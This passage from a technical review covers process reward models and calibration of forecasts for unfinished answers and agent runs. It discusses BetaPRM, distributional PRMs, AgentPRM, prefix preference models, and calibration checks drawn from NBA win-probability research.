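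Each change is the difference between one estimate and the next, except the last, which is the difference between the final estimate and the actual result. With their λ of 0.95 and no discount for later rewards, the target after step 1 in the example is 0.09, close to the inherited label of 0. The weight on the actual result is λ raised to the number of remaining steps, which is 0.81 here but only 0.38 with 19 steps remaining. The blend is therefore close to an inherited label on short runs.

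They compared the blend with rollouts on two simulated environments and school mathematics problems. For each task, the rollout method used one starting run and 16 rollouts from every step, while the blend used 16 complete runs. The rollout method needed 1.9 times as many tokens as the blend in WebShop, an online store, 2.8 times as many in BabyAI, a grid world, and 1.5 times as many in mathematics. If all steps are equally long, the token ratio should be about (T − 1)/2 for a run of T steps. The measured ratios fit runs of about four to seven steps. For a 20-step run, the rollout method would need nearly ten times as many tokens as the blend.

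Each PRM then chose the best of 64 attempts. In mathematics, the PRM trained on the blend reached 74.7%, and the one trained on rollouts reached 65.0%. In WebShop, they reached 74% and 72%, a difference of two tasks in 100. However, the rollout targets followed the any-success rule, so the comparison does not show that the blend is better than plain success rates from the same rollouts.

### How far to trust an estimate

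A single PRM score doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Two prefixes might both score 0.5, the first because its chance of success is clearly 50%, and the second because it is unclear whether a key step is valid, which makes a 10% chance and a 90% chance equally likely. Reaching a 90% chance of at least one success takes four attempts from the first prefix and 16 from the second.

BetaPRM, which Li and colleagues introduced in May 2026, gives two numbers for each prefix, a success probability μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the estimate is more reliable. Together they define a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value of the true probability is. Its standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)), so at μ = 0.75 it is 0.19 if κ is 4 and 0.04 if κ is 99.

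BetaPRM trains on the counts of successful rollouts. For any given success probability, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over the plausible probabilities gives the *beta-binomial* chance of K successes in N rollouts:

P(K) = C(N, K) × B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β)

Here α = μκ, β = (1 − μ)κ, C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose which K of the N rollouts succeed, and B is the beta function. Training adjusts μ and κ to maximize the probability of the observed counts.

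Suppose two PRMs both estimate a success probability of 0.5 for a prefix. The first puts all its probability on 0.5, while the second has a κ of 2, which makes every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible. If 8 of 16 rollouts succeed, the first PRM assigns that count a probability of 19.6% and the second assigns it 5.9%. If 12 succeed, the probabilities are 2.8% and 5.9%. High confidence therefore improves the training score only when the estimate is about right. Li and colleagues strengthen this effect by adding a penalty on high κ when the estimate μ is far from the observed success rate K/N.

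Their training set has 565,096 step-by-step solutions to questions about images, with 16 rollouts for each of about 3.2 million prefixes, or roughly 51 million rollouts in total. They tested the method only on questions with images because they know of no other public PRM training set that includes the number of successful rollouts.

For comparison, the researchers trained standard PRMs on the same data, with K/N as the target. This target is unbiased because the noise in K/N averages out over enough similar prefixes, but a PRM trained on it can't indicate how uncertain its estimate is. Each PRM was then used to choose among the same 16 answers to each benchmark question. Averaged over four benchmarks, BetaPRM's choices were correct 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more often than the standard PRMs' choices, depending on the base model. Part of this gain may come from tuning, because BetaPRM's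 selection rule has two settings that the researchers chose from a small grid, and the standard rule has none.

The researchers also used κ to reduce computation. Their procedure starts with four answers and stops if the leading answer's lower confidence bound is above every other answer's upper bound. Otherwise, it returns to a doubtful step in a competing answer and samples four new continuations, up to a total of 16. Compared with always sampling 16 answers, this used 16.76% to 33.57% fewer tokens across two base models and four benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2 points.

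Those savings seem to depend on κ. When Li and colleagues used a standard PRM and measured uncertainty as √(μ(1 − μ)), accuracy was lower in all eight cases and token use was higher in seven. But these experiments mainly test ranking and provide little evidence about calibration.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) tests calibration. It leaves an existing PRM unchanged and trains a second model on the PRM's internal activations to estimate quantiles of the success probability. The 10% quantile, for instance, is the value that the success probability has a 10% chance of falling below. An earlier method trained a separate output for each quantile, so its 70% quantile could be lower than its 60% quantile, which is impossible for true quantiles.

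Their solution comes from *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. On a number line, the most efficient way keeps everything in order, so the lowest tenth of one distribution goes to the lowest tenth of the other. Quantiles cannot cross if the map keeps this order. The researchers guarantee that it does by using the slope of a convex function as the map, because that slope never decreases. The map is *conditional* because it depends on the PRM's activations for the particular prefix.

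They trained the method on success rates from eight rollouts per prefix and tested it with six language models. On AIME problems, which were not in the training data, it cut the PRM's ECE by an average of 52%, compared with 25% for the earlier method. On MATH500, an easier set, it cut ECE by an average of 70%, but those scores include problems from the training data.

The AIME estimates are still poor. The ECE stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six models and fell from 0.57 to 0.09 for the sixth, Llama-3.2-1B. That model solves almost none of the problems, so a forecast near zero is nearly always right.

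Rollout noise also affects the quantiles. Ma and colleagues train on observed success rates, which vary more than the underlying success probabilities. For a prefix with a success probability of 0.5, the 10% quantile of the success rate in eight rollouts is 0.25. A perfectly trained model would therefore predict a wide range even when there is no uncertainty about the probability itself. BetaPRM avoids this in principle, because the binomial part of its formula accounts for the sampling noise.

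### Linking the steps to the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the final result into the scores of the individual steps. Their method, *conditional reward modeling*, estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes a correct answer unreachable, given that no earlier step did. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that nothing has gone fatally wrong by step t is

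S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

After the last step, S is the probability that the answer is correct. The reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)), and these rewards add up to the logarithm of the final S.

For the five-step solution above, a PRM might estimate h as 0.05, 0.05, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05. S is then 0.95, 0.90, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.31. The third step has a reward of −0.92 and no other step's reward is below −0.11, so most of the penalty falls on the sign error.

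Zhang and colleagues describe S(t) as the likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer, but their own equations make this true only at the end. Before then, S(t) behaves like the score of a mistake-detecting PRM, which starts at 1 and can only fall. A real success probability rises when the model gets through a difficult step, as it does from 0.60 to 0.70 in the example. Multiplying S(t) by the chance that all the remaining steps go well would turn it into a success probability.

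Training raises the final S for correct answers and lowers it for wrong ones. For wrong answers, it also raises the estimated probability that the first fatal error was at the labeled step. The step labels come from the Math-Shepherd data, so the method still relies on rollouts. These labels are also uncertain. If a prefix has a 10% chance of success, eight rollouts will all fail 43% of the time, making success from that prefix seem impossible.

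In an experiment on MATH500, step labels made the PRM better at choosing a correct answer from 128 candidates. It was right 38.2% of the time when trained only on final results, 47.6% with a tenth of the step labels, and 56.6% with all of them. Without step labels, it also did worse when choosing among 128 answers than among eight. Final results alone were therefore a weak source of training for this model, though a larger set of answers might have partly made up for that.

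### When the environment cannot be reset

A developer can continue a half-written proof from its text alone, but continuing a half-finished agent run also requires restoring the environment. This is easy in a simulator that can save its state, but may be impossible if the agent has already sent an email or bought something. Repeating the same actions from the beginning works only if the environment responds the same way each time. Even when rollouts are possible, each one can involve many slow calls to tools and websites.

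*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) estimates the value of each action from complete runs, without restarting the agent partway through a task. The agent attempts each task several times from the beginning, and a program groups the runs that share the same history and then take the same action. The target for that action is the group's average result. Each round uses 10,000 runs for a training set of 3,257 household tasks in ALFWorld, or about three per task. Matches must therefore become rare after the first few actions, and when only one run matches, the target is just that run's result.

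Choudhury calls this system AgentPRM, and it scores each action of a partial run. A later system from Xi and colleagues, also called AgentPRM, does the same using the blended targets described above. Xi and colleagues argue that a step in an agent run often isn't clearly right or wrong. An agent that clicks the wrong link can go back, and an agent that has to log in before posting a comment must first leave the page where it will post. Scoring steps by the chance of eventual success handles both cases.

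Their PRM also trains on the change in value from each step to the next. They tested it on a 3-billion-parameter agent, with a search that keeps eight partial runs and tries eight actions from each. The agent completed 76.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 54.5% when a PRM trained on inherited labels guided the search. In BabyAI the scores were 89.8 and 89.1, so the advantage depends heavily on the task. Performance also dropped when the researchers removed the training on changes, so the blended targets alone don't explain the WebShop gain. Like BetaPRM's results, these are evidence about ranking rather than calibration.

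The easiest alternative to a PRM is to ask the agent how confident it is. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (January 2026) tested this on completed runs, with poor results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the agent's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.454 and an AUROC of 0.593. The average probability the agent gave to the words of its last step did little better. Confidence in the last step can overstate the chance that the whole task succeeds. If a task has five independent parts that each succeed 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 59% of the time, but the agent may be 90% sure of the part it has just finished.

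The paper's own method scores only completed runs. It summarizes a run in 48 features, all computed from the number of tokens in each step and the probabilities the model assigned to those tokens. They include the agent's confidence in its first and last steps, how much that confidence varies, and how it changes between steps. A logistic regression then estimates the probability of success from these features. On GPQA, this lowered the ECE to 0.102 and raised the AUROC to 0.706.

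On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, the ECE fell from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031, but the AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. Much of the improvement in ECE may therefore come from matching the agent's low success rate. The labels are also imperfect, because another language model graded the answers and agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample.

The researchers suggest that the same features could give early warnings during a run, and they prove that the best possible forecast can only improve as the prefix grows, provided the features of a longer prefix contain everything in the features of a shorter one. The 48 summaries do not meet this condition. For example, once the agent takes a fourth step, its confidence in that step replaces its confidence in the third as the "last step" feature. The most useful feature was most often one describing the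 first or last step, and the last step of a run has not happened yet when someone has to decide whether to let the agent continue.

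## What does it mean to prefer one unfinished answer to another?

A proof is either correct or not, but a summary or a piece of advice has no such test. Developers instead show people two answers and ask which they prefer. A reward model trained on these choices gives each answer a score, and the *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

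Two unfinished answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on score differences.

The probability of preferring one answer to the other depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same probability as scores of 102 and 101, so a single score, unlike a 70% win probability, can't be interpreted on its own.

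### Scores that training leaves open

In value-guided decoding, a language model proposes several possible next tokens (words or parts of words), and a reward model scores the prefix that each would produce. The chance of choosing a token is then proportional to

P(token) × e^(β × score of the longer prefix)

where β sets how much the scores count. An earlier method called ARGS does this with a reward model trained only on full answers.

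Rashid, Wu and colleagues prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024, Theorem 1) that a reward model trained on choices between full answers can give a partial answer any score. The training formula contains only the scores of full answers, so if each score is a sum of token contributions, training constrains only the sum. A three-token answer with a score of 3 could be 1 + 1 + 1, 0 + 0 + 3 or 5 − 7 + 5, and all three would fit the recorded choices equally well.

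In their example, every token contributes zero except the last, which contributes the whole score. Suppose the language model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%. If both of the longer prefixes score 0, both probabilities are multiplied by 1 and stay the same. This happens at every later token until the last, so the reward model doesn't guide decoding until the rest of the answer is already written, even if it ranks full answers perfectly. If the prefix with the less likely token had scored 1 instead, that token's probability would have risen from 40% to 64% (with β = 1).

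The theorem describes what training allows, which may differ from what a trained network does. A network uses the same weights for short and long texts, and a prefix can look much like a short full answer. Rashid and colleagues also ran a test on 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair, and a full-answer reward model agreed with their choices on 80% of the pairs shown in full. Agreement was only 50% when the summaries were cut to a quarter of their length, 43% at half and 50% at three quarters. These results fit the theorem but are weak evidence, because there were only about ten pairs at each length and the researchers removed ties. Random guessing would agree on at least eight of ten pairs about 5% of the time.

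### A win probability between two unfinished answers

Rashid and colleagues address this by training the reward model on prefixes as well. They cut both answers in a pair to the same length and label the prefix of the preferred answer as the winner, so the label is inherited from the comparison of the full answers. They acknowledge that people find unfinished texts hard to compare and that most preference datasets contain no such comparisons.

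Their Lemma 2 shows that, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a reward model trained on these labels learns a Bradley–Terry probability for two prefixes that equals the chance that people prefer the answer completed from the first to the one completed from the second. Labels that seem wrong for their prefixes do no harm on average, as with other inherited labels.

A preference between two unfinished answers is the probability that one will turn out better than the other once both are finished. The closest comparison in sport is probably two golfers playing separate rounds, where a forecaster knows both scores after nine holes and estimates who will finish ahead. The answers don't affect each other, just as neither golfer's shots affect the other's.

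Like any success probability, the forecast depends on the policy that continues the answer. In Lemma 2, the continuations come from the preference dataset, so the policy is whatever mixture of people and models wrote the dataset's answers. Controlled decoding, an alternative, trains its prefix scores on rollouts from the model that will write the answer. The scores then reflect that model's policy, but Rashid and colleagues point out that developers have to repeat the training for each new model.

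The scores are also hard to compare as an answer gets longer. Training compares prefixes of equal length, so adding 10 points to the score of every 50-token prefix would not change any of the comparisons. A rise in score between the 20th token and the 50th is therefore not evidence that the answer is improving.

The lemma has another difficulty, because one score per prefix can't represent every set of preferences. In an invented example, each prefix has three equally likely endings, and judges always prefer the higher-quality ending.

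| Prefix | Quality of its possible endings | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 or 9 | 5/9 against B |
| B | 1, 6 or 8 | 5/9 against C |
| C | 3, 5 or 7 | 5/9 against A |

A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of either answer being preferred in every comparison. However much data there is, the lemma therefore holds only when differences between scores can represent the true preferences.

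Prefix training clearly helped with one task, summarization. In tests by Rashid and colleagues, summaries guided by it had an average reward of 2.36, measured by a separate full-answer model, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and −0.11 for unguided sampling. The ARGS result also shows that the full-answer model's prefix scores were quite useful. Part of the gain over ARGS came from sampling tokens instead of always taking the best one. Without sampling, prefix training reached 2.06. In dialogue, prefix training without sampling had the same average reward as ARGS, −0.97.

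### When the better-looking start is the worse bet

Suppose a model has to count the numbers from 1 to 1,000 that contain the digit 7, and someone stops two attempts partway through:

- **Prefix A:** "There are 100 numbers with a 7 in the units place, 100 with a 7 in the tens place and 100 with a 7 in the hundreds place."
- **Prefix B:** "Maybe count the ones with no 7."

Prefix A is clear, correct and apparently almost finished, but the obvious next step is to add the three counts of 100, which counts numbers such as 77 twice. The correct answer is 271. Prefix B has hardly begun, but it leads to an easy calculation. Of the 1,000 numbers, 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 have no 7, which leaves 1,000 − 729 = 271.

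Say that a weak model succeeds 40% of the time from A and 90% of the time from B. If judges prefer a correct answer to a wrong one and otherwise choose at random, the chance that B wins is

1/2 + (0.90 − 0.40)/2 = 75%

A perfectly trained prefix reward model would score B 1.1 points higher than A, but a person asked which prefix reads better would probably choose A. For a stronger model that succeeds 95% of the time from either prefix, the preference would be 50%.

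The 75% preference doesn't determine either prefix's probability of success. Probabilities of 50% and 0% would give the same preference, as would 100% and 50%. A preference can therefore help a developer choose between two prefixes, but it can't show whether either is worth finishing.

Some evidence suggests that this happens with real texts. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, used two large language models in place of human judges to compare unfinished dialogue answers. The models' preferences matched the eventual winner less than 45% of the time after five tokens and less than 65% of the time after 50.

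Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) make the same distinction for mathematics in *From Correctness to Utility*, noting that a valid step can leave the rest of a solution fragile, while an incomplete or unusual one can contain the key idea. They had six small models continue each prefix eight times and compared the success rates, rather than inheriting labels. They then trained a Bradley–Terry model on 280,000 pairs of prefixes, with a target of 50% for ties.

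When this model guided a search with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, using 100 initial samples, 73.6% of the answers were correct. A model trained on the same pool of prefixes to give value-style scores reached 53.0%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage to measuring *gain*, the success rate with a prefix minus the rate without it. But both prefixes in a pair belong to the same problem, so the rate without a prefix cancels out when they are compared. The advantage may instead come from comparing prefixes in pairs or from using six solvers.

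Labels inherited from complete answers take much less work to obtain. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how often these labels still hold after an answer is shortened. They cut the longer answer in each pair to the length of the other, had a model finish it again and compared the results. The original ranking held in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the data. This was a mild test, because one answer was always complete and the other lost only its end.

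### How well do full-answer models score prefixes?

Other researchers have found that full-answer reward models often give prefixes scores close to the final ones. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, scored answers to 50 prompts after each block of 32 tokens. The correlation with the final score rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, found a correlation of 0.81 between the scores of the first 100 tokens and the full answer. In mathematics, *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) compared scores halfway through a step with scores at its end and reported an R² of 0.63 (a correlation of 0.79).

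These results make the worst case in Theorem 1 look unlikely for the models tested. But a prefix is part of the full answer, so some correlation between their scores is inevitable. Suppose each quarter of an answer adds an independent amount to the score, with equal variance. If a model scored only the text so far, without predicting the rest, its scores would have a correlation of √(1/4) = 0.50 with the final score after one quarter and √(3/4) = 0.87 after three quarters.

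Quamar and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens, so the first block was at least a quarter of each answer. Overlap alone could therefore produce their 0.51. Their 0.97 is higher than 0.87, but some answers may have ended by the third block, and later text may also affect the score less. Variance among candidate scores was more than 75% lower in the fourth block than in the first.

The same thing happens in basketball. In Stern's random-walk model, the half-time lead has a correlation of 0.71 with the final margin only because the points already scored still count. The lead helps predict the winner, but the correlation doesn't show that a win probability based on it is accurate.

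In Wang and colleagues' data, some answers were shorter than 100 tokens, so the "prefix" was the full answer and the two scores were identical. The data also combined answers to many different prompts. If a reward model gives high scores to both the prefix and the full answer whenever a prompt is easy, the correlation between the two scores rises, but this doesn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same prompt.

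Even a perfect correlation wouldn't establish calibration. If score differences between prefixes are half as large as they should be, the correlation doesn't change, but a 95% preference becomes 82%. And because the same reward model produces both scores, errors in what it rewards will affect both and can make them agree.

Results are less encouraging for comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested seven ordinary reward models on the first halves of such answers. The models identified the eventual winner 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% for full answers. Xie and colleagues found 57% accuracy after five tokens and 60% after 50. Even a perfect forecaster would score below 100% on unfinished answers.

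### Training for consistency

Xie and colleagues propose that a reward model should have *score consistency*, meaning that if one full answer scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes should score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. A useful forecast can't strictly satisfy this. Suppose prefix A can become an excellent answer or a poor one, while prefix B, of the same length, becomes an average answer. A must score at least as high as B because the excellent answer beats the average one, and B must score at least as high as A because the average answer beats the poor one. The two prefixes must therefore have equal scores, however likely A is to end well.

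Their method, SP-PRM, doesn't impose the rule strictly. It cuts pairs of answers at random lengths and trains on inherited labels with the same formula as Rashid and colleagues. It also checks each pair with a second reward model, the reference model, which is trained on full answers. It drops a pair if the reference model doesn't prefer the eventual winner's prefix, and gives the remaining pairs more weight when the reference model is more confident.

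SP-PRM improved GPT-4's evaluations of answers by 3.6% to 10.3% across dialogue, summarization and mathematics. In one dialogue experiment, GPT-4 rated answers from a guided search at least as good as unguided ones 68.0% of the time with the original reward model and 74.3% with SP-PRM. Without the reference model's check, the figure fell to 64.7%. One recipe produced without the check began "Eggs eggs beat." Training on inherited labels alone did worse than no prefix training in that experiment, although inherited labels had helped with Rashid and colleagues' summaries.

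The check makes the scores less calibrated. In the digit-counting example, if the reference model ranks the tidier prefix A above B, the check would drop every pair in which B's answer won. That would leave only the 25% of pairs that A won, and the reward model would learn that A always wins. The scores may produce more readable text, but they no longer estimate the probability in Lemma 2. Measured consistency was also modest, at most about 65% after 50 tokens.

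Nikulkov's method keeps the usual Bradley–Terry training on full answers and adds two penalties. One pulls each prefix's score toward the final score, much like an inherited label, and the other pulls it toward the next prefix's score, as in bootstrapping. With the largest model (32 billion parameters), accuracy on half-answers rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on full answers stayed at about 93.5%. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, half-answer accuracy rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%.

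These scores estimate the *expected final score*, so the prefix with the higher score can differ from the one more likely to produce the preferred answer. Suppose one prefix always ends with a score of 0, while another ends with 6 a quarter of the time and −2 otherwise. Both have an expected score of 0, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives each a 50% chance. But applying the formula to each possible ending and averaging the results gives the riskier prefix only a 34% chance. Nikulkov also found that the trained scores only approximated the expected final score, with smaller errors for longer prefixes.

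## How is calibration checked when the forecast changes at every step?

The usual calibration check is a *reliability diagram*, which sorts forecasts into bins and plots the success rate in each bin against the average forecast. If one diagram combines live forecasts from every stage of a game or run, early forecasts that are too high can cancel out late forecasts that are too low.

In an invented example, a value model rates 400 agent runs twice, once near the start and once near the end. Each rating is either 40% or 70%, and 220 of the runs (55%) succeed.

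| Rating | Successes, early | Successes, late | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25 of 100 (25%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| 70% | 195 of 300 (65%) | 85 of 100 (85%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |

The pooled diagram shows perfect calibration, with an ECE of zero. But within each stage, every rating is off by 5 or 15 points, and the ECE is 0.075 both early and late. Suppose a developer pays for an expensive last step only for runs rated at least 80% likely to succeed. Late runs rated 70% would not get that step, though 85% of them succeed.

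The average rating also falls from 62.5% to 47.5%, so anyone who knew the model's record could predict that its early ratings would drop.

### Calibration at each moment of a basketball game

An obvious approach is to check calibration separately at each stage. *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (Yeh, Rice and Dubin, 2020) did this for the home-team win probabilities that ESPN published during 1,213 NBA games of the 2018–19 season. ESPN updates its forecast after baskets, fouls, changes of possession and other events, about 470 times in a typical game. The researchers left out overtime and interpolated linearly between updates, so every game had a forecast at every moment of regulation time.

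They then made a reliability diagram for each moment by ranking the forecasts and putting a tenth of the games, about 121, in each of ten bins. For each bin, they compared the median forecast with the share of games that the home team won. They didn't use fixed bins such as 0–10% and 10–20% because most forecasts late in a game are close to 0% or 100%, which leaves the middle bins nearly empty.

Each share needs a margin of error, and the textbook formula fails near 0 and 1:

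share ± z × √(share × (1 − share) / n)

If the home team wins all 121 games in a bin, this interval has no width, so even a forecast of 99% would count as an error. Yeh and colleagues used the *Wilson interval*, which keeps a reasonable width when the win rate is near 0% or 100%. With their adjustment for testing ten bins at once, it would run from about 94% to 100% here.

Joining the upper limits across all forecasts and moments gives one *calibration surface*, and joining the lower limits gives another. The forecasts pass if the plane on which the win rate equals the forecast lies between the two surfaces. Because such plots are hard to read, the researchers also reduced them to two lines over game time. One line shows the smallest value, across all bins, of the upper limit minus the forecast. If it drops below zero, the forecasts in at least one bin were too high at that moment. The other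 line does the same for forecasts that were too low.

A separate check covered the most extreme forecasts. ESPN gave the home team more than a 99.5% chance of winning at some point in 555 games, and the home team won 553 of them. It gave the home team less than a 0.5% chance in 343 games, and the home team won one of them.

ESPN's forecasts were generally well calibrated throughout the game, but the margins of error were wide. In a bin of 121 games where the home team won half, the margin was about 12 percentage points either way, so the check could easily miss an error of 10 percentage points at a single moment. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner later used a similar check on 8,265 NBA games from the 2018 to 2024 seasons, almost seven times as many, and found errors, mostly late in the game and in forecasts near 0 or 1.

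A constant forecast of 59.3%, the home teams' winning percentage over earlier seasons, also passed Yeh and colleagues' calibration check. They therefore also tested *skill*, using the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores at each moment. A further test squares this difference and sums it over the whole game, so it can detect a small but lasting advantage.

By this test, ESPN's forecasts were significantly better than those of models that used only the teams' pre-game strength or only the score difference. They were not significantly better than those of a logistic regression that used both, with weights estimated separately for each moment from the previous season's games. The regression's Brier score was slightly better for most of the game, and ESPN's was better only in the last moments.

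ESPN's additional information had no measurable benefit over a full season, but this doesn't prove that possession, fouls and injuries are useless for forecasting. The test is conservative, and the researchers warn that it may need more than 500 games to separate two good models. The regression also used ESPN's pre-game forecast as its measure of team strength, so the comparison covers only how each model updates that forecast during the game.

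### The highest forecast for the losing team

Checking forecasts at fixed moments can miss errors that matter to someone who acts when a forecast reaches a threshold. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner tested for these errors by finding the losing team's highest win probability in each game.

Suppose a team starts with a win probability of p, and its forecast is a martingale that moves without jumps. The forecast must either reach some higher value x or end at 0 without reaching it. Since the average has to stay at p, the chance of reaching x is p/x. From there the team loses with probability 1 − x, so the chance that it reaches x and then loses is p(1 − x)/x. Adding the same expression for the opponent, which starts at 1 − p, gives

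P(the losing team had reached x) = (1 − x)/x = 1/x − 1

for any x higher than both teams' starting probabilities. The losing team should therefore have reached 90% in about 11% of games and 95.2% in 5% of games. Real forecasts jump when a team scores, which makes these figures upper limits.

In ESPN's NBA forecasts, 6.3% of games fell into the 5% tail, about 100 more games than expected. The 95% interval for the excess was 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Teams also lost more often than the forecast implied after their win probability first passed 95%. ESPN's American football forecasts showed no such excess, with 4.5% of games in the tail.

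A developer who accepts an agent's work as soon as its rating passes 95% selects the same kind of moment. A calibration check after the fifth or tenth step would not show how often that rule accepts incorrect work.

### What an agent's confidence can reflect

Agents complicate the check because their tasks differ in difficulty and their runs differ in length. Many agents also state their confidence in the current step rather than in the whole run, and multiplying those figures doesn't give a reliable probability for the run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proves this with a two-step agent whose steps both depend on the same coin flip. Each step has a 50% chance of success, so the product is 25%. But the run succeeds 50% of the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

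Hathidara studied agents that state, at each step, the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. That probability can reflect task difficulty, step number or the quality of the attempt, and only the last counts as foresight about the attempt. Hathidara uses four versions of AUROC to separate the three.

| AUROC | What it compares | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one | Task difficulty, step number, quality of the attempt |
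| Between-task | The same steps, but using the average confidence for each task | Task difficulty |
| Within-task | Steps from successful and failed attempts at the same task | Step number, quality of the attempt |
| Depth-matched | Steps with the same number in attempts at the same task | Quality of the attempt |

For example, suppose an agent makes four one-step attempts at an easy task and four at a hard one. It forecasts an 80% chance of success for each attempt at the easy task, and three succeed. It forecasts 20% for each attempt at the hard task, and one succeeds. The pooled and between-task AUROCs are both 0.75, but the within-task AUROC is 0.50 because the agent gives the same forecast for every attempt at a given task.

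Step number can inflate even the within-task AUROC. Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds in three steps and another fails after 30, and the agent starts both with the same confidence and lowers it by one point at every step. The within-task AUROC is 0.95, because most of the failed attempt's steps come after step three and so have lower confidence. The depth-matched AUROC is 0.50, because the two attempts have equal confidence at each step they share.

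Hathidara first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on recorded runs, rewarding it for confidence close to the eventual outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Each task had only one recorded run, so only the pooled AUROC was available. For comparison, a regression predicted success from the step number and output length alone. TextWorld is a set of text adventure games.

| Environment | Confidence, untrained | Confidence, trained | Step number and length only | Trained, with step number and length removed |
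|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The regression beat the trained agent in two of the three environments. The last column shows the result for the trained confidence after removing the part that step number and length can predict. The result is well above the untrained agent's 0.48 to 0.53, so training added something. But that could be knowledge of which tasks are easy. The WebShop figures also rest on only about 20 successes.

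A value model can reasonably use the step number. If most successful attempts finish within ten steps, an attempt still going at step 20 has a worse chance of success, and a calibrated forecast should reflect this. But counting steps doesn't require a model, so a value model is only worth running if it forecasts better than the step count alone.

The online experiments trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld and tested it on 128 new tasks. All four versions of the reward used the Brier score. The "balanced" versions gave successes and failures equal weight. A *spread* term discouraged confidence near 0 or 1, while a *dispersion* term encouraged confidence that differed from the average for the task.

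| Training | ECE, all steps | ECE, first three steps | Pooled AUROC, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.689 |
| Brier, spread | 0.115 | 0.051 | 0.761 |
| Balanced Brier, spread | 0.114 | 0.054 | 0.765 |
| Brier, dispersion | 0.054 | 0.116 | 0.790 |
| Balanced Brier, dispersion | 0.053 | 0.133 | 0.737 |

Over all steps, the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but Hathidara attributes much of this drop to the agent learning the base rate. The agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Before training, it succeeded in 20.1% of its attempts, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts because failed attempts lasted much longer. If every failed attempt used the full 30 steps, the successful ones took about seven on average.

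The Brier score over all steps fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, about what a constant forecast would score. Depending on the agent, 4.6% to 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Always forecasting that share, p, gives a Brier score of p(1 − p), which also ranges from 0.044 to 0.054. In the first three steps, the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the 0.151 to 0.162 of a constant forecast.

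Pooling also reverses the ranking of the four methods. The two with the lowest ECE over all steps had the highest ECE at the start, so pooled ECE is a poor basis for choosing a model for early decisions. With the Brier reward and dispersion term, the agent's average confidence in the first three steps was 11%, while about 19% of its attempts succeeded.

The gain in AUROC came mostly from identifying which tasks would fail. In the first three steps, the between-task AUROC rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, though only one of the four gains was statistically significant. The within-task AUROC was 0.606 before training and 0.585 to 0.661 afterward, and no version met the success criterion Hathidara set in advance. The within-task results come from only 15 to 20 tasks per agent, because a task counts only if some attempts succeed and others fail, so a small improvement could have gone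 undetected.

Knowing early which tasks will fail helps a developer decide when to hand a task to a person, but not which of eight attempts at the same task to continue. On TextWorld, training raised the within-task AUROC in the first three steps by 0.07 on the tasks that allowed a direct comparison. But the trained agent's average was only 0.506, about the same as guessing.

A similar weakness appears in longer research tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five models for their confidence at every step while they searched the web for answers. Halfway through a run, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an average AUROC above 0.60. At 90% of the run, all were still below 0.70. The AUROC of stated confidence then rose to 0.85 at the last step.

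The researchers attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 86.8% of runs contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. Confidence stated before the last switch was almost unrelated to the outcome, with correlations below 0.15. Five steps after that switch, the correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5.

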